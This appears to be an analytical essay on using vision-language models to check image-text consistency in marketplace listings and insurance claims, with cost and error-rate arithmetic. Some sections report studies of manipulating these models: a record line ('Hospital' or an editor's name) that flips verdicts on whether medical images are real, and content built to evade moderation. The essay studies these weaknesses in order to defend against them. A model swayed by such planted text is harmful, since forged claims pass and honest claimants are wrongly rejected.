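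A model can do the same damage by choosing between the image and the text without reporting that they conflict. If it enters "running shoe" in the marketplace's database, the entry is correct but hides the seller's conflicting claim.

Missed mismatches are also hard to discover. Reviewers check only the cases the model flags, so the operator soon learns how many flags are wrong, but learns of a missed mismatch only if a customer complains or someone audits old cases. A confidence threshold won't help much if the model is as confident when it wrongly accepts a mismatch as when it answers correctly.

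### Systems already in use

Tencent's shopping models have hundreds of uses in WeChat, including catalogue management and livestream shopping, and Xie and colleagues report that they handle about a billion requests a day. The company's test for mismatched images and titles has 1,897 cases drawn from its own business data. In each case, the model must list the pictures unrelated to the product's title, and an answer counts only if the list is exactly right. The best model scored 91.7, so it got about 157 cases wrong. The score doesn't show whether the model overlooked unrelated pictures, which would let suspect listings through, or rejected good ones, which would hold up honest sellers.

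Insurers use VLMs to read claims. *A Hybrid Architecture for Multi-Stage Claim Document Understanding* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Fullerton Health, a healthcare company that handles claims in nine Asia-Pacific markets. The system processes tens of thousands of claims a week from Singapore and Vietnam. Its VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, works with separate text-recognition software to extract details such as the patient's name, the hospital and the amount from scans and photographs. The system extracted 87% of the details correctly from 4,200 documents, about 30% of which were handwritten.

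The system is meant to read claims, not detect fraud, but its errors would affect any fraud check that used its output. Suppose the claim form and the invoice both give the total, and the system reads each one correctly 87% of the time. If the errors are independent, both readings are right only 76% of the time, so the totals would appear not to match in up to 24% of honest claims.

One of the system's corrections could also hide a real mismatch. To make the data consistent, it replaces each extracted hospital name with the most similar name on a list of known hospitals. If a forged invoice uses an invented clinic name that resembles a real hospital's, the stored record may show the real hospital. Keeping the original reading next to the corrected name would avoid this.

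*A new fraud threat for insurers* (Davison, 2026) describes a system that the software company SAS built for an insurer facing a surge of fake receipts. The system reads the text, looks for signs of image manipulation and has a language model assess the content. The resulting risk score can lead to automatic approval, review by a person or rejection. This account comes from the vendor's side and gives no error rates, so it doesn't show how well the system works.

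Some refund systems check even less. *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 merchants and 13 people who had worked for shopping platforms, one of whom had done both. A platform worker said that claims of up to 20 yuan (about $3) are basically approved directly, and that the platform treats the cost as an internal loss. A merchant described a system that decides from a simple description that a product is faulty and refunds the buyer at once. Another platform worker said that chatbots often accept an AI-generated image as evidence of a quality problem. The interviews can't show how common these failures are, but they show that some platforms pay refunds before anyone has examined the evidence.

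### How one line in a record changes the verdict

An insurer often receives a medical image with a patient record. *Text Over Image* (Chiu, Chung and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the record can change a model's verdict on whether the image is genuine.

The researchers began with 1,200 real images: 500 chest X-rays and 500 close-up images of skin lesions from public collections, and 200 children's chest X-rays from a private one. They used Google's image editor to alter a copy of each to show a different diagnosis. Another model checked the copies, and a clinician reviewed those that passed. This gave the researchers a real and a fake version of every image.

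Seventeen models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and several medical VLMs, judged each version under five conditions. In the first, they received only the image. In the second, they also received a basic record of the patient's details and diagnosis. The other three conditions added a line about the source to that record: "Hospital", "AI-preprocessed", or a statement that Nano Banana, as Google's editor is popularly known, had edited the image.

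The line about Nano Banana reduced accuracy on real images by an average of 61.1 percentage points. The accuracy of MedGemma-27B, a medical model from Google, fell from 97.6% to zero on the public chest X-rays. Larger models weren't consistently more resistant, and Qwen3-VL-32B did much worse than the 8B version. "AI-preprocessed" also reduced accuracy, but by less.

The models weren't obviously wrong to trust this line. A person who reads that software has edited an X-ray would also doubt the X-ray, and the image itself may contain nothing that proves it is unedited. Chiu and colleagues call this condition an upper-bound stress test. It best shows how an incorrect entry in a record could delay an honest claim.

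The high starting accuracy is also less impressive than it looks, because many of the models were poor at detecting fakes from the image alone, and a model that calls everything real gets every real image right. Adding the Nano Banana line raised accuracy on fakes by about 60 points, but only because the models were following the text, and a fraudster wouldn't include that line.

A fraudster would give "Hospital" as the source in the record. When the record named a hospital, models accepted as real between 46% and 75% of the fakes they had detected with the basic record, depending on the image collection. But the overall share of fakes detected hardly changed on the two public collections and fell slightly on the private one, because many models had detected few fakes to begin with.

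Some of those reversals may also be due to chance. Suppose a model calls each fake image "fake" 10% of the time, at random. If it judges the same images again, it will reverse 90% of its correct verdicts, even if the record is unchanged. Giving each model the same record twice would show how many reversals the word "Hospital" causes.

### Separating the image from the record

Chiu and colleagues also asked the models for a second verdict, based on the image alone, in the same reply. When the Nano Banana line made a model wrongly reject a real image, the medical models tended to change both verdicts, while general-purpose and commercial models more often changed only the final verdict. A disagreement between the two verdicts could serve as a warning, but the model has already read the record before giving either one, so a separate run without the record is a cleaner test.

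In the proposed remedy, GPT-5-mini first marks any entry in the record that could settle the question without the image. The system replaces these entries with "Unknown" and runs the VLM again to see whether its verdict changes. It also has the VLM judge the image without the record and rate its confidence as high, medium or low. The system normally uses this image-only verdict. If replacing the marked entries changed the earlier verdict and the VLM's confidence in the image is not high, the system uses the verdict based on the edited record.

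The table shows how often three remedies corrected MedGemma-27B's verdict after the Nano Banana line had changed it from right to wrong.

| Images | Cases | Told to ignore the source (%) | Image alone (%) | Full method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public chest X-rays | 488 | 17.2 | 91.8 | 99.2 |
| Skin lesions | 500 | 1.8 | 92.6 | 99.8 |
| Children's chest X-rays | 198 | 28.3 | 96.5 | 100.0 |

Removing the text worked, but telling the model to ignore the source had little effect. This supports giving a model the photograph and the seller's text separately.

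The results don't show that the full method detects forgeries. The number of chest X-rays, 488, equals the 97.6% of the 500 real images that MedGemma had judged correctly with the basic record. If all the cases in the table are real images, as this suggests, a program that always answered "real" would score 100%. A fairer test would include fakes with a false hospital source, the case an insurer should worry about.

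### When most flags are wrong

Even a fairly good model can produce mostly false alarms, because most listings are honest. Suppose a marketplace checks 100,000 listings, 1% of them mismatched, with a model that performs as well as the fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 did on CLASH. It would detect 76.9% of the mismatched listings, or 769, and flag at most 8.8% of the consistent ones, or about 8,700. The 8.8% is an upper bound because Popordanoska and colleagues counted every wrong answer about a consistent pair, including answers that didn't report a conflict.

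Of the 1,000 mismatched listings, the model catches 769 and misses 231. It also wrongly flags about 8,700 of the 99,000 consistent ones, so only about 8% of its flags are right. If *p* is the share of listings that are mismatched, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{dp}{dp+f(1-p)}$$

The next table uses the same model but changes how common mismatches are.

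| Mismatched listings (%) | Caught | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Flags that are right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 77 | 23 | 8,791 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 769 | 231 | 8,712 | 8.1 |
| 5 | 3,845 | 1,155 | 8,360 | 31.5 |
| 10 | 7,690 | 2,310 | 7,920 | 49.3 |

The same model would look much better on a test set in which half the listings are mismatched, because about 90% of its flags would be right. Overall accuracy is also misleading. At a mismatch rate of 1%, the model judges 91% of listings correctly, but a program that always answers "they match" is right 99% of the time without catching any mismatches.

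When mismatches are rare, reducing false alarms helps reviewers more than catching extra mismatches does. At a 1% mismatch rate, if a model caught every mismatch but still flagged 8.8% of consistent listings, only 10% of its flags would be right. If it still caught 76.9% of mismatches but flagged only 1% of consistent listings, 44% of its flags would be right.

The right mismatch rate depends on the business. For property and casualty insurance, it is probably lower than the rate in the last row of the table. Davison writes that about one in ten losses in that industry involves fraud, but many fraudulent claims contain no mismatch between image and text.

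### What misses and reviews cost

Whether so many false alarms are acceptable depends on what they cost. Suppose a review costs $2, a missed mismatch costs $40, and reviewers always reach the right decision. The table compares three policies for the same 100,000 listings.

| Mismatched listings (%) | Accept everything | Review flagged listings | Review everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $4,000 | $18,700 | $200,000 |
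| 1 | $40,000 | $28,200 | $200,000 |
| 5 | $200,000 | $70,600 | $200,000 |
| 10 | $400,000 | $123,600 | $200,000 |

At a mismatch rate of 1%, the model saves about $11,800 compared with accepting every listing, although 92% of its flags are wrong. At 0.1%, using the model costs more than the mismatches would. Reviewing flagged listings saves money when the cost of a miss, multiplied by the share of flags that are right, exceeds the cost of a review. A miss therefore has to cost more than about $25 at the 1% rate, and more than about $230 at 0.1%. A marketplace might use the model to check luxury bags but not phone cases.

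These sums leave out the cost to honest sellers. If each false alarm also costs $1.35 in delayed sales or time spent answering questions, the saving at the 1% rate disappears. An insurer should probably set this cost much higher, because a false alarm can delay someone's treatment.

### Honest mismatches and careful forgeries

A real mismatch is still weak evidence of fraud. An honest seller may upload the wrong photograph, copy an old title or show the red version of a shoe that comes in three colours. *Bridging Modality Gaps in e-Commerce Products via Vision-Language Alignment* (2025) describes other honest differences, which arise because sellers' text often contains promotional claims and photographs may not show details such as storage capacity.

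Suppose one in ten of the mismatched listings is fraudulent, and the model catches fraudulent and honest mismatches equally often. At the 1% rate, about 77 of its roughly 9,500 flags would be for fraudulent listings, or fewer than one in 100. A sensible first response to a flag is to ask the seller to correct the listing. Rejecting the listing or suspending the seller would require other evidence.

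Fraud can also occur when the image and text agree. Zhang and colleagues interviewed merchants and platform workers, who described AI-generated pictures of mould on durians, cracks in shoes and a snapped phone case. A buyer who sends a fake picture of mould on a durian will also write that the durian is mouldy. A VLM comparing the picture with the message would correctly find no conflict, even though both contradict the actual fruit. Some buyers also forge chat records to show that a merchant agreed to a refund, adding false evidence that agrees with the rest.

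Dishonest sellers can produce consistent listings too. The model in *Bridging Modality Gaps in e-Commerce Products via Vision-Language Alignment* writes a title and a list of attributes from a seller's photograph. This saves honest sellers time, but the model would also write a matching title for a stolen photograph. If many sellers adopt such tools, mismatches may become rarer in both honest and fraudulent listings. The remaining flags would then be less likely to be correct, unless false alarms also fell.

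Dishonest sellers can also adapt their material to pass the check. *EVADE-Bench* (2025) tested 26 models on Chinese shopping content designed to evade moderation. GPT-4o scored 59.6% on a lenient measure and 29.1% on a strict one. When GPT-4o described the image and GPT-4.1 then made the decision, the scores were 61.7% and 32.8%. The gain is small, and part of it may come from using a second model.

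*OmniVL-Guard* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL-235B, a large open model, scored 57.4 on fake combinations of images and text without special training, while a purpose-built detector scored 79.4. The detector was trained on other collections of fakes, so specialised training can carry over to new material. Qwen3-VL did much better on fake text alone (88.7) than on altered images alone (60.9), although those scores come from different tests.

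Merchants often use more than the picture and the message to judge a claim. One doubted a claim because the phone case in the picture had snapped too neatly across the middle. Another rejected a claim about a detached zip because the zip was sewn into the garment and couldn't have fallen off a new one. Both merchants used their knowledge of how products are made, and a check that only compares the picture with the message leaves that knowledge out.

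Comparing claims with one another can also help. One merchant found the same altered photograph in simultaneous claims against four shops. Each claim might look consistent by itself, but the shared photograph makes all four suspicious. Merchants also search for earlier copies of an image, examine the camera data stored in the file, and ask for video from several angles. But customers often refuse to provide live video of themselves opening the parcel, and for cheap goods, proving fraud can cost more than the refund.

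### How much human review adds

The cost estimates assumed that reviewers always reach the right decision, but people also struggle to spot good fakes. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI*, from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), describes a study of 17 radiologists in six countries. AI-generated X-rays were realistic enough to deceive them even when they knew some of the images were fake. A claims handler without medical training is unlikely to do better, so sending a suspicious X-ray to a person doesn't settle whether it is genuine.

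A reviewer may also trust the software's verdict too readily. Zhang and colleagues list this tendency, called automation bias, among the problems in refund disputes. According to their interviews, some platform workers check the software's flags by hand before contacting a customer because they know it makes mistakes. But platforms often uphold a refund that their system has already granted, even when the merchant later produces evidence against it. This may reflect a policy of favouring customers more than any individual's excessive trust in the software.

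The interviews don't measure how often reviewers change a correct judgement because a machine disagrees. An operator could measure this by giving reviewers similar cases with a correct machine verdict, a wrong one or none. If they make more mistakes with the wrong verdict than with none, they are deferring to it. The test should include cases the machine confidently passes, since those matter most for missed fraud.

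Even a little deference to the model has a large effect when most of its flags are wrong. In the example with a 1% mismatch rate, reviewers who wrongly uphold 5% of the false alarms will reject about 436 honest listings. Too little trust is also harmful, because reviewers who see 92 false alarms in every 100 flags may start dismissing flags quickly. If they dismiss a fifth of the real mismatches the model flags, the number missed rises from 231 to about 385.

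A model's explanations may not protect reviewers from either mistake, since GPT-5 often marked the wrong part of the picture in the GAVEL test. A safer procedure would have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the model's. One platform already brings in two more colleagues when a large sum is at stake, although people who discuss a case may also influence one another.

### Designing a check around its errors

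An operator should first test the model on its own cases, because CLASH doesn't cover the stock photographs, size variants and deliberate deception that a marketplace has to deal with. The test should include honest listings as well as mismatched ones, and keep different kinds of mismatch separate, since some are much harder to detect than others.

The results should give the miss rate and the false alarm rate separately, with the number of cases behind each. The operator can then recalculate the costs when the share of mismatched listings changes.

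To find missed mismatches, the operator has to check listings the model passed. In the example with a 1% mismatch rate, about one passed listing in 390 is mismatched. A random sample of 1,000 would contain two or three on average, and about 8% of such samples would contain none. A reliable estimate would need a much larger sample, which is expensive at $2 a review.

A cheaper method is to add listings with known mismatches to the normal flow and count how many the model catches. With 500 of them, the margin of error around a 76.9% detection rate would be about four percentage points. The operator must remove these listings before customers see them. Artificial mismatches may be easier to detect than real fraud, so it is still useful to review a smaller random sample of the listings the model passed.

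The system should also limit repeated attempts. If a fraudulent listing has a 23.1% chance of passing each time and the attempts are independent, a seller who submits three versions has a 55% chance of getting at least one through, and a seller who submits five has a 73% chance. Telling sellers exactly which detail caused a rejection helps honest ones correct mistakes but also shows dishonest ones what to change. A marketplace could fully explain a seller's first rejection and send repeated rejections to a person for review.

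Text that a claimant or seller controls should not count as proof that an image is genuine. If a record names a hospital as the image's source, the insurer can confirm this with the hospital or have a model judge the image without that entry. Reviewers should still be able to see any entry the system removes or corrects, since a false source may be evidence of fraud.

The wording of the result affects what people do with it. A claims handler would take "verified" to mean that someone has established the facts, but a VLM that finds no conflict has established much less. It may have misread the photograph, failed to make the comparison, or correctly found that a forged picture agrees with a false statement. The system could instead report "no conflict found in product type or colour; material not checked". For an expensive item, the marketplace would still need independent evidence, such as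 a code on the product that a reviewer can scan.
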